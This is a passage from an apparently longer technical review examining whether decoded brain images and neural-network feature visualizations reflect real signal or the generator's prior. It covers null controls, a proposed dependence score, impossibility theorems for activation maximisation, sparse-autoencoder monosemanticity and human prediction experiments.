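This effect can be strong. For example, suppose the brain signal carries each number of the code separately, with added noise of variance 1. If a number has mean 0 and variance v among the training images, the best linear prediction multiplies its noisy value by v/(v + 1). A number with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%. If few training images contained circles, a circle would have little effect on the predicted code, even if the brain signal were clear.

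The formula applies only to linear translators. Shirakawa's team suspects that more flexible translators may be even more prone to collapse, but Zhang and colleagues treat the argument as only a rough guide for translators of that kind.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled data

The original study of StableDiffusionReconstruction generated five pictures for each test photograph and presented the one most similar to the photograph. Shirakawa's team wanted to know how much this selection alone could achieve. In the test recordings, they shuffled each voxel's values among the photographs, independently of the other voxels. This kept the values realistic but removed any information about which photograph the volunteer had seen. The team then generated five pictures from the shuffled data, kept the best, and still obtained convincing matches.

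They published examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. A rough calculation suggests it need not be rare. If each of the five attempts landed at random in one of 40 equally common clusters, at least one would land in the right cluster 12% of the time. A researcher with several hundred test photographs could then easily fill a page with good matches.

The original Brain-Diffuser study didn't select pictures this way. In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto used a fairer procedure for their own method. They generated five pictures for each photograph and chose three at random to show.

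### The recovery check

A wrong picture may come from the translator or the generator. The recovery check tests the generator alone. The researcher computes the true code from the original photograph, gives it to the generator in place of the predicted code, and checks whether the generator reproduces the photograph. If it doesn't, the method would not be accurate even if the translator predicted the code perfectly from brain activity.

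With the true codes, iCNN produced pictures that closely resembled the originals. StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser produced pictures that had the right kind of content but did not look like the originals. When the team tested Brain-Diffuser's codes one at a time, the VAE code produced a close copy of the original, but the CLIP features produced a substantially different image.

In *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report figures for a newer system that decodes electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. They gave its generator true codes, codes predicted from EEG, and predicted codes for other images. "Identification" in the table is the share of comparisons in which CLIP rates the picture as more similar to its own photograph than to another.

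| Input to the generator | Pixel correlation | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| True VAE code | 0.997 | 100% |
| True CLIP features | 0.288 | 99.98% |
| Codes predicted from EEG | 0.277 | 83.0% |
| Codes predicted for other images | 0.112 | 49.1% |

With true CLIP features, identification is almost perfect although the pixels match poorly. A picture can therefore score high on identification and still get the layout wrong.

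### What a decoder can score from the category alone

Many studies report this kind of two-way identification, in which guessing scores 50%. Shirakawa and colleagues worked out what a decoder would score if it recognised the category of a photograph and nothing else. Suppose the test photographs are spread evenly over k categories. The comparison photograph comes from the same category with probability 1/k, and the decoder then has to guess. Otherwise it picks the right photograph with probability q. For a large test set, the expected accuracy is

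accuracy = (1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q.

Suppose the decoder never confuses two categories, so q is 1, but draws the same giraffe for every photograph of a giraffe. It scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 75% with two categories, 0.05 + 0.9 = 95% with ten, and nearly 99% with 40, the approximate number of clusters in NSD.

A two-way identification score can be above 50% even if the category is wrong. In the test with whole clusters removed, the score for the predicted features often stayed above that level although the translator had failed to place them in the right cluster. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) therefore also uses object detectors to measure more directly how often the picture contains the right object, such as a zebra, or at least something of the right kind, such as any animal.

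### The dependence score

Zhang and colleagues propose a general way to measure how much of a score depends on the brain signal. Let S(x) be the score of the picture generated from recording x, and let x₀ be a recording from a different trial, which serves as the null control. The dependence score is

Λ = average S(x) − average S(x₀).

The trained decoder, the target image and the generator's random seeds all stay the same. A normalised version divides the drop by the part of the original score that lies above chance:

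Λ̃ = Λ / (average S(x) − chance).

A value near 0 means the score is about as high with the wrong recording as with the right one, while a value near 1 means the score falls to about chance without the right recording.

Λ depends heavily on the choice of null control. The between-trial null uses the recording for any other image, usually one from a different category, while the within-category null uses the recording for a different image from the same category. In the earlier example with ten categories, the decoder that recovers only the category scores 95%. Under the between-trial null, its score falls to 50%, so Λ is 45 percentage points and Λ̃ is 1. Under the within-category null, it draws the same picture as before and still scores 95%, so Λ is 0. Only the within-category null shows that the decoder recovers nothing specific to the particular photograph.

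Li and colleagues used a between-trial null, so their figures in the last two rows of the table are enough to calculate Λ and Λ̃. For identification, Λ is 33.9 percentage points and Λ̃ is about 1.03, slightly above 1 because the null scored just below chance. For pixel correlation, where chance is 0, Λ is 0.165 and Λ̃ is about 0.60. The remaining 40% of the correlation doesn't require the right recording and probably reflects what the system's pictures and ordinary photographs have in common. The identification result is good evidence that the pictures depend on the EEG signal, but it doesn't show whether they reflect anything in the signal beyond the kind of object.

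Λ is a proposal that nobody has yet validated on independent data. Zhang and colleagues list its sensitivity and specificity among the open questions, and warn that even a positive result under the within-category null does not confirm every visible detail. Λ also can't test anything its underlying score ignores. If the score ignores layout, for example, Λ can't show whether the layout came from the brain.

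In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) restricted the brain signal instead of replacing it. They compressed the roughly 14,000 voxels that Brain-Diffuser uses into 50 numbers and trained the translator on those. Brain-Diffuser kept 95% of its performance on CLIP similarity, 89% on pixel correlation and 75% on DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. About 16 independent directions accounted for nearly all the variation in the 50 numbers.

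Mayo and colleagues conclude that the generator's prior contributes most of what appears in the pictures. Their results support this, but a bottleneck of 16 numbers can still distinguish a great many kinds of scene. The small bottleneck shows that the method needs little information from the brain, but it doesn't show that this information has no effect on the pictures. The team therefore recommends reporting the scores from random input and from true codes as reference points alongside the curve.

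### One decoded signal, three image priors

If the generator supplies part of the content, changing the generator should change the picture even when the decoded signal stays the same. Li and colleagues tried this with one volunteer, averaging 80 EEG recordings for each image. They predicted the image's features from the average and searched for a picture with matching features in three ways:

- They adjusted the pixels directly, with no explicit prior.
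- They used a deep image prior, an untrained convolutional network that draws the picture while the search adjusts its weights. The network has never seen a photograph, but its structure favours some images over others.
- They guided a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

A stronger prior made the pictures look more plausible, but it could also change the object's identity, its pose or the layout. This is direct evidence that the same decoded features can lead to pictures with different content, depending on the prior.

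Some content, including mistakes, remained when the prior changed. One picture showed a striped dalmatian, an error the team attributes to the EEG prediction and not to the generator. Errors in decoded pictures therefore do not always come from the generator.

The comparison covers only four images, too few to show how often either kind of error occurs. The team started with eight images that the system had already identified correctly, and chose these four partly because pictures made from their true features looked good. The three searches also measured the match differently, so the prior may not explain every difference between the pictures.

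### Replies to the criticism

iCNN's success in the recovery check is an important reply, because iCNN also uses a trained image generator. A learned prior does not have to override the signal if the code contains enough detail and the search has to match it. Shirakawa's team found that a prior can even help. By adjusting pixels alone, they could recover a photograph reasonably well from about the 11th of VGG19's 19 layers. With an untrained network as the prior they could use the 13th layer, and with a trained generator the 15th. In these cases, the generator filled in missing detail correctly.

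Human judgements are also evidence that diffusion-based pictures contain some information from the brain. Zhang and colleagues compiled results from two benchmark reports in which 500 raters judged pictures of six simple shapes and six complex scenes. The raters had to identify which of two pictures was decoded from the right recording, when the same method had produced the other from a different brain pattern. The method applied the same prior to both pictures, so realism gave neither an advantage.

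| Method | Simple shapes | Complex scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 88.5% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| StableDiffusionReconstruction | 49.0% | 50.2% |

Brain-Diffuser's pictures clearly depended on the recording, even for shapes, while StableDiffusionReconstruction did no better than guessing. Brain-Diffuser's large lead over iCNN on scenes disappears on shapes, as expected if having learned familiar categories helps it. The results on scenes may partly reflect the category of scene alone, because the comparison picture could show an entirely different kind.

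More varied training data may solve much of the problem. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues spread a fixed number of training examples over more clusters. The translator never identified a new cluster when trained on only a few, but with enough clusters it identified new ones as reliably as familiar ones. The number required grew roughly in line with the number of dimensions in the code, so the training images had to cover each direction but not every combination of directions. This may work less well with real brain data, but *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* reports that adding synthetic brain recordings helped decoders generalise to concepts missing from the real training data.

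A different translator can also help. The collapse formula assumes that every number in the code depends on the same voxels. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) analyses sparse regression, which selects a small set of relevant voxels for each number. The paper shows mathematically that sparse regression can reduce errors when data are scarce, if each number depends on only a few voxels.

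### Where the comparison with network features breaks down

Each brain recording in these experiments corresponds to one photograph, but a feature has no single true image. A unit that detects whiskers, for example, should respond to many cats and perhaps to a brush. The recovery check therefore has no direct equivalent in activation maximisation, because there is no true code to feed in. It can still be used for feature inversion, which starts from a known photograph.

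Mental imagery lies between the two cases because researchers can compare the decoded image with the picture a volunteer memorised earlier and was trying to imagine, but they can't observe what the volunteer actually imagined. In the results that Zhang and colleagues compiled, MindEye2, another diffusion-based decoder, had the highest score for complex scenes that volunteers were looking at, 90.6%. Its score fell to 64.8% for imagined scenes, while Brain-Diffuser's fell only from 88.5% to 82.7%. Tests where the answer is known may therefore not identify the best method for cases where it is unknown, and the same could be true of methods for picturing network features.

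Output dimension collapse is also less of a concern for an ordinary activation search, which has no translator to train on a limited set of recordings. Researchers can measure the feature's exact activation for any picture as often as needed, whereas testing a picture on a brain requires another scan. The dependence score needs only a score and a null control, so researchers can adapt it to network features even without a true image.

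## What one strongly activating picture leaves open

The criticism's third premise would hold even if the generator added nothing to the picture. A feature's activation depends on the image, and even a perfect search for the maximum finds only one image. The search doesn't show how quickly the activation falls as that image changes, or whether it rises again for other images.

Take two imagined units that respond to fur, and let x be the share of an image that fur covers. The first unit stays at 0 until fur covers half the image, then rises steadily to 1. The second rises from the start and reaches 1 at the halfway mark:

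f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

An image full of fur gives both units their highest activation, and an image without fur gives both their lowest. A photograph that is half dog and half lawn gives the first unit an activation of 0 and the second an activation of 1. Someone who has only the picture of fur can't tell which unit it came from. This would still be true if the flat parts of the functions sloped slightly upward. The full-fur image would then be each unit's only maximum, and their activations for the dog on the lawn would still differ greatly.

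### What the theorems rule out

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, use a pair of functions like these to prove a general result. They scale pixel values and activations to lie between 0 and 1, and they give the viewer more than a researcher usually has: the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the exact activation of each. The viewer may then apply any rule whatsoever to predict the activation f(x) of a new image x. The theorems cover three goals, from hardest to easiest:

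- predicting f(x) exactly
- predicting f(x) to within a chosen error
- predicting whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum

One rule needs no insight at all. If the viewer always guesses the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum, the error can never exceed half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

The first theorem states that, for most kinds of function, no rule has a better guarantee than this. For any rule and any unit f of these kinds, another unit f′ of the same kind has the same two images and the same two activations, but the rule is wrong about f′ by at least half the range on some image.

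The fur units show why, because a rule receives identical information about both and so must predict the same activation g for the half-covered image. The true activations are 0 and 1, so the two errors, |0 − g| and |1 − g|, add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. The easiest goal fails for the same reason. The half-covered image is at one unit's minimum and the other's maximum, so giving the same answer for both units is wrong for one of them.

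Extra knowledge about the unit helps only if it excludes one member of every such pair.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Do the two images allow reliable prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No |
| The network is the best fit to some training data | No |
| It consists of straight-line pieces | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixel values increase | No |
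| It is convex (curved upwards like a bowl) | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit | Only for the easiest goal, if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The fur units belong to each of the first five classes because they only rise, they consist of straight-line segments, and a large enough network can compute any function of that kind exactly. Convex functions need a different pair because f₂ isn't convex. For them, the worst-case error is at least a quarter of the range instead of half, which still rules out arbitrarily accurate prediction.

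A limit on the rate of change can rule out the pair. Each fur unit rises from 0 to 1 over half the available distance, which requires a slope of 2. If the viewer knew that the slope never exceeds 1, the function would have to be a straight line from 0 to 1 over the full distance, and the two images would determine it completely.

It is more surprising that weighted sums fail, since they are about the simplest functions there are. Consider an image of two pixels with brightness L on the left and R on the right, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and two units with activations

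a₁ = 0.95 L + 0.05 (1 − R), a₂ = 0.05 L + 0.95 (1 − R).

Both units activate most when the left pixel is white and the right one black, and least when the colours are swapped. An all-white image gives 0.95 for the first unit and 0.05 for the second. The image that activates both units most doesn't show which of its two pixels matters to each. The picture with the dog's eyes and fur in *Feature Visualization* has the same problem on a larger scale.

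For weighted sums, adding a penalty to the search can solve this problem. If the search subtracts the squared distance of each pixel from mid-grey, the best image for the first unit has a left pixel of 0.975 and a right pixel of 0.475. The right pixel stays close to grey, so it evidently matters little. Geirhos and colleagues note that such penalties could make prediction reliable for functions of this kind. But a unit deep inside a network is not a weighted sum of pixels.

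Adding more top images doesn't remove the difficulty either. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave differently near them, so the same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most.

### Whether practice needs a guarantee

The theorems concern the largest error over every possible image, including noise that no camera would record. Researchers labelling a unit mostly care about typical errors on photographs, so this worst-case standard may be stricter than they need. Geirhos and colleagues say that similar results hold for average errors, but with constants that depend on the number of pixels. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, the guarantee could become very weak.

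The theorems also leave open how often the partner function f′ occurs in trained networks. People given such pictures predict activations better than chance, which is consistent with the theorems, since a viewer's assumptions may happen to suit those units. Geirhos and his co-authors argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, and that each belongs to a large family. They acknowledge that nobody knows how likely training is to produce them.

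They looked for a sign that simpler units are easier to interpret. They started the search from photographs that strongly activate a unit and measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to interpret units better when these changes were smaller (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, the distance of the whole search path from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretation (0.02), so the evidence is weak.

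Some pairs of cells in the brain respond most strongly to the same picture. Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells from complex cells in the visual cortex. Both prefer stripes of a particular width and orientation, but a simple cell responds only if the light and dark bars fall in the right places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, consider a slightly uneven complex cell, whose activation stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the bars but is highest for one. A search for the maximum returns a single striped patch for each cell, so neither picture shows the main difference between them.

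The theorems show that a correct prediction depends on an assumption about how the unit behaves away from its peak, and that this assumption can't come from the picture. They don't show that pictures usually mislead. The viewer in the theorems can't check the assumption, but a researcher who has the network can, by running the network on as many other images as needed.

### A check on Inception-V1

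A generated picture that explains how a network processes photographs should activate mostly the same units throughout the network as photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit corresponds to a known label. They picked ten labels at random and generated ten pictures for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*, which doesn't use a learned generator.

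At every layer, they compared the activations caused by two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether the same units rank high for both. They scaled the scores using photographs, so that 1 means the two images are as similar as two photographs with the same label, such as two cats, and 0 means they are only as similar as photographs with different labels, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

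Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the generated pictures scored close to 0 for similarity to photographs of their own label. This means that photographs of cats, for example, were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to the pictures generated for "cat". Similarity rose only in the last third.

The low scores extend into layers that earlier work describes as responding to parts of objects. Differences there are harder to dismiss than differences in early layers, since a picture can have odd colours or textures and still show the right object. To check whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, the team used NINCO, a collection of photographs whose subjects are not among the ImageNet labels. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO subject were much more similar to each other than the generated pictures were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary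 change of subject matter therefore doesn't explain the result, although generated pictures may differ more from normal photographs than NINCO images do.

The check is evidence against treating these pictures as a record of how Inception-V1 processes photographs. But it covers only one network, one method and ten labels, and it doesn't show that the labels people would read from the pictures are wrong.

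Passing the check is necessary for that kind of trust but not sufficient. Suppose a unit responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A generated picture of a realistic cow in a meadow would pass easily because it would activate the same units as the photographs, but a viewer would wrongly label the unit "cow". Real photographs pass almost by definition, whatever the unit responds to, and the output of a good diffusion model might too.

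Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its pictures change while its behaviour on natural images stays practically the same.

### Facets and unrelated meanings

A unit's activation can have several peaks, and a search that climbs from one starting point reaches only one of them. Sometimes the peaks are different appearances of one idea, called facets. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit that responds to balls. The ordinary search produced one picture, but searching for several different pictures at once revealed several types of ball.

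The same kind of search had exposed the fur texture behind the apparent dog's head. It compares pictures by which channels tend to be active together in each, a measure borrowed from software that copies artistic styles, and rewards them for differing. This reward can add unrelated details such as eyes. It can also make pictures differ in unnatural ways, for example by mixing types of ball instead of showing footballs in one picture and golf balls in another.

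Cadena and colleagues developed a similar search for early layers. They maximise the sum of the activations of a batch of images, a term for natural appearance, and λ times the smallest distance between any two images in the batch. The smallest distance works better than the average because the average can be high when the images gather in two opposite groups. For the complex cell, four of six images converged on the same striped patch when λ was 0. With a suitable λ, the images spread evenly over all positions of the bars.

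The team then applied the search to a layer of VGG-19. They at least doubled the smallest distance between images, and increased it up to a hundredfold for some units, while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. The largest increases may partly reflect how similar the images were initially. A version of the network with random weights showed much less variety, so the tolerance came mainly from training. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position or rotation of its lines. Another responded to round shapes of many sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its field. Repeating the ordinary search from different random starts missed much of this variety.

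A unit with several facets is harder to label, but a broader word such as "balls" may still fit. No such word fits the polysemantic unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Rewarding variety can add unrelated content to generated pictures, so a researcher who sees cars in one needs to check that the unit also responds to photographs of cars. The search can also miss cars when the unit does respond to them. If only one random start in twenty leads to cars, twenty runs have a 36% chance of never producing one (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

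The article concludes that single neurons may not be the right units of meaning. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that a network stores concepts as directions across many units. Suppose a cat produces the activations (0.8, 0.6) in two units and a car produces (0.8, −0.6). The first unit's activation is 0.8 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. If the effects add, an image containing parts of both gives (1.6, 0). A search for an image that maximises the first unit's activation will then favour a hybrid of cat and car that doesn't match any photograph.

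A sparse autoencoder could help. If its dictionary contains the entries (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), it can describe the cat with the first alone and the car with the second alone. A picture of either entry should then show a single concept.

### Raw channels and dictionary entries in Stable Diffusion

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026), Adam Szokalski and Mateusz Modrzejewski compared the two kinds of feature directly. They studied one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training on images of everyday subjects in many artistic styles. They made pictures of the layer's raw channels, then of features from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer.

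A diffusion model processes an image at many noise levels, and a feature may play a different role at each. So for each feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose up to three levels at which it was most often among the most active, and made separate pictures for each level. They discuss four features in detail.

| Feature | Generated pictures | Highest activation | In normal use | Training images that activate it |
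|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | fur, feathers, eyes, noses and paws mixed together | 14.3 | 3 to 5 | dogs, cats and bears |
| Raw channel 1214 | butterfly shapes at one level, noise at the others | 11.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 | varied, including a butterfly |
| Entry 9984 | coloured strokes from top left to bottom right | 10.6 | up to 3 or 4 | varied subjects with a diagonal layout |
| Entry 10331 | a human figure at two of three levels | 6.7 | not given | human figures in various styles |

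Entry 9984 is the best case for generated pictures. The training images that activate it share a diagonal but no object or texture, and the diagonal is hard to notice without a hint. The generated pictures provided that hint at all three noise levels. The entry is much like the imagined diagonal unit whose pictures showed roads and staircases, except that the pictures for entry 9984 contain little besides the diagonal.

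The contrast with the raw channels is less clear than it looks. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call channel 25 polysemantic, but every training image they show for it contains an animal, so it could equally be a broad feature for animal parts such as fur, paws and feathers. They also attribute the raw channels' poor pictures to the search finding activations far above the normal range. Yet they treat the picture for entry 9984 as informative, although its activation was roughly as extreme, at about three times the normal maximum.

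#### The starting image

The most serious limit is that the search begins with a picture Stable Diffusion generated while the feature was turned up. For a dictionary entry, turning the feature up means adding a large multiple of its direction to the layer's activations. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski began from random noise instead, the search ended in noise for every feature they tested, with or without the sparse autoencoder.

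The finished picture may therefore contain something that the model tends to draw when the feature is turned up but that doesn't necessarily activate the feature. At one of its noise levels, entry 10331 gave plain images that resembled the starting image, with an activation of only 1.8. In the two main successes, though, the later search seems to have added the important content, the strokes and the figure. The starting images for entry 9984 had no consistent diagonal, and those for entry 10331 were mostly a uniform grey-blue.

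Random seeds can also produce convincing content. While choosing how strongly to amplify raw channels, the researchers saw a house-like shape for one channel, then found the same shape for unrelated channels with the same seed. This small null control correctly led them to dismiss the shape, but they report no similar comparison for the four features in the table. One could search for entry 9984 from an unrelated entry's starting image, and search for a different entry from 9984's starting image. If the diagonal appeared in the first search but not the second, the case that it carries meaning would be much stronger.

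#### Judging by eye

The researchers judged all the pictures by eye. They tuned the method by comparing grids of images and keeping the settings that looked better, and for each feature they kept the better result of two noise treatments. These choices can change what a picture appears to show. In entry 14, the picture looked like a muddy crowd under weak constraints and like cables under stronger ones. The cables matched the training images and may well be the better answer, but choosing them relied on evidence from outside the pictures.

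The researchers tuned the method on only the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 dictionary entries, so three of the four features in the table were not used for tuning. They report that many entries gave clear pictures, but not what share did, and a few good examples can't establish that. The two kinds of feature also ended up with different settings. For example, raw channels received more smoothing, while dictionary entries had a penalty that kept the latent code close to its usual distribution. Each kind had settings that suited it, but the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the sparse autoencoder.

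### Do dictionary entries have single meanings?

A sparse autoencoder addresses the fourth premise of the criticism, that a feature may have no single meaning, but only if its dictionary entries are more specific than the units they replace. It does little about the third premise, because each entry is still a function of the image and a picture still shows only that function's peak.

Some studies assume that each dictionary entry corresponds to one concept. Colin and colleagues used dictionary entries in their experiments with human viewers for this reason, but their results don't test the assumption.

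Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, computed with DINOv2, with more weight for pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. A feature that responds only to koalas scores high, and one that responds to both telephones and rulers scores low.

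For CLIP, the original neurons scored about 0.01. The best dictionary entries reached 1.00 in the largest autoencoders, which had 64 times as many entries as the layer had neurons. Average scores for entries were much lower, ranging from 0.12 to 0.23 in CLIP's last layer, depending on the type and size of the autoencoder. An entry chosen for an illustration may therefore be much clearer than a typical one.

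To find out what such differences mean to people, the team showed 71 participants the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement fell to 66% when the scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, and to 56% when they differed by less than 0.1. The gap between an original neuron and an average entry is usually about that small, so people would often notice the improvement but be far from unanimous.

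Part of the gap may also come from how the score treats neurons whose activations are rarely zero. The score rescales each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1. A dictionary entry is 0 for most images, so those images don't affect its score. An original neuron can take positive and negative values, so a neutral image may land near 0.5 and still carry considerable weight. The score then comes close to the average similarity of all images in the collection, which would explain why the original neurons have almost identical scores, with a spread of only about 0.0003. The gap was smaller when CLIP replaced DINOv2 as the measure of similarity, with original neurons in the last layer averaging 0.48 and dictionary entries between 0.54 and 0.62.

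Entries with clear meanings can also leave much of a layer undescribed. With one active entry per image, the average score was 0.37, but the autoencoder accounted for only 31% of the variance in the layer's activations. With 50 active entries, it accounted for 75%, but the average score fell to 0.07.

Similarity between images is an imperfect measure of whether an entry has a single meaning. Entry 9984 would probably score low, because images that share only a diagonal layout have dissimilar DINOv2 embeddings. An entry that responds to a few nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, although it might not represent any general concept.

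*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a dictionary can go wrong, each of which affects what a picture would show. One concept may split across several entries, so that each picture looks like the whole concept but covers only part of it. A general entry may fail to activate on some cases that more specialised entries cover. For example, an entry for birds might not activate for penguins, and a picture of a robin would not reveal this. Concepts that often occur together may merge into one entry. An entry may even mark different concepts by different activation strengths, and the maximising picture would then show only the concept with the strongest activation.

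Their own test compares entries with attributes that people have annotated, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. For each attribute, they find a small group of entries that tends to be active when the attribute is present. They then use pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain belly and a striped one. Going from plain to striped, the entries matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. This guards against entries that only respond to a background on which the attribute often appears.

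As a control, the team also ran the measures on untrained autoencoders with random weights. Of the measures they evaluated, only their matching score and paired-image test reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. A good score on another measure may therefore reflect the autoencoder's structure more than what it has learned. Their standard is strict in that it gives no credit to an entry for something nobody annotated, such as a diagonal layout.

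Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, partly because there were more entries to choose from. But in the tests with paired images, the matched entries tended to respond less reliably as the dictionary grew. Dictionaries of moderate size gave the best balance for both CLIP and DINOv2.

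## Whether viewers can read the pictures and predict the feature

If a unit responds to fur but viewers all see a dog in its picture, they agree on the picture's content but will predict the unit's responses badly. To find out whether a picture is semantically grounded as well as legible, researchers have to ask viewers to predict how the unit responds to new images.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a separate measure for each. The value of an explanation for prediction is

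gain = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it),

where P is the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour on new cases. For agreement, the survey suggests a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if two viewers always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance. Suppose two viewers sort pictures into "animal" and "object", each uses both labels half the time, and they agree on 80% of the pictures. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Viewers can reach a high kappa even when the pictures give no gain.

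### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well pictures help people predict activations inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of Inception V1 and nine that activate it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activates it strongly. Participants who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

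In one condition, the team generated the 18 reference images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In another, it used photographs, which it had intended only as a simple baseline. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

| Reference images | Generated | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
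| One strongest only, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Without any reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to 50%, so the generated pictures raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. The photographs raised it by about ten points more. They also made participants more confident in their correct answers and almost four seconds faster. The last row of the table is closest to the common practice of publishing a single picture for each feature. In that row, participants who saw the generated picture scored only 15 points above chance.

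Neither viewers' inexperience nor the choice of channels explained the weaker result. People with experience of such networks did no better than beginners, and channels the team had picked for their clear pictures did not give significantly higher scores than random ones. The second finding also counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance from participants, and the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the feature's activation. They also admit they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not tell why.

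### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of generated pictures could reasonably reply that you can't tell from a photograph of a dog whether the eyes or the whole face drives the unit, whereas a generated picture is supposed to isolate the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this supposed advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

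The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. If the unit responds to eyes, for example, someone who knows this should choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

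The team recruited 323 people online and analysed 50 for each type of reference image. Participants chose correctly 68% of the time with generated pictures, about 8 points more than the 60% they reached with no reference images. They scored 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and generated pictures, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The differences between these types of reference image were not statistically significant.

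Simple rules that ignore the unit came close to these scores. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 points, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

The square's fixed size limits what the test can detect. A square may cover both an eye and the surrounding fur, and when the two squares change the activation by similar amounts, even a correct idea of what the unit responds to may not help a viewer choose between them. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference in activation was larger. But the test was designed to favor pictures that isolate what causes a unit to activate, and generated pictures did no better on it than ordinary photographs.

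The team also compared participants' choices trial by trial. Average agreement (kappa) never exceeded 0.40, and people who had seen generated pictures were relatively inconsistent with one another. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people pick up the same information from natural images because they are more used to them.

### Larger models and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used one network from 2014, and newer networks might have units that are easier to picture. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine models. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters and the largest has 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses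 passed every quality check.

With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every model, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet. Generated pictures were less helpful than photographs in every comparison. They were significantly more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, though still much less useful than photographs. Such training should leave fewer noisy patterns for the search to exploit.

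The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. The reference images stayed the same, but the photographs to choose between now came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. About 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs lie above that level, so these photographs still activated the unit strongly. Accuracy fell close to chance when the reference images were generated pictures. When they were photographs, accuracy also dropped sharply, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

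The third premise of the criticism predicts this drop, because a picture of a feature's peak response doesn't show the rest of its behaviour. The researchers considered whether the harder photographs might belong to a separate kind of response, which would make the task unfair. They concluded that this was unlikely because the distribution of activations has a single hump that tapers off smoothly. However, a unit that responds to both cats and cars could also have a single hump if the two produce similar activations.

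### How far elimination and resemblance can go

A participant can also solve the two-photograph task by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show sweetcorn and one of the two photographs does too, the participant can correctly choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to.

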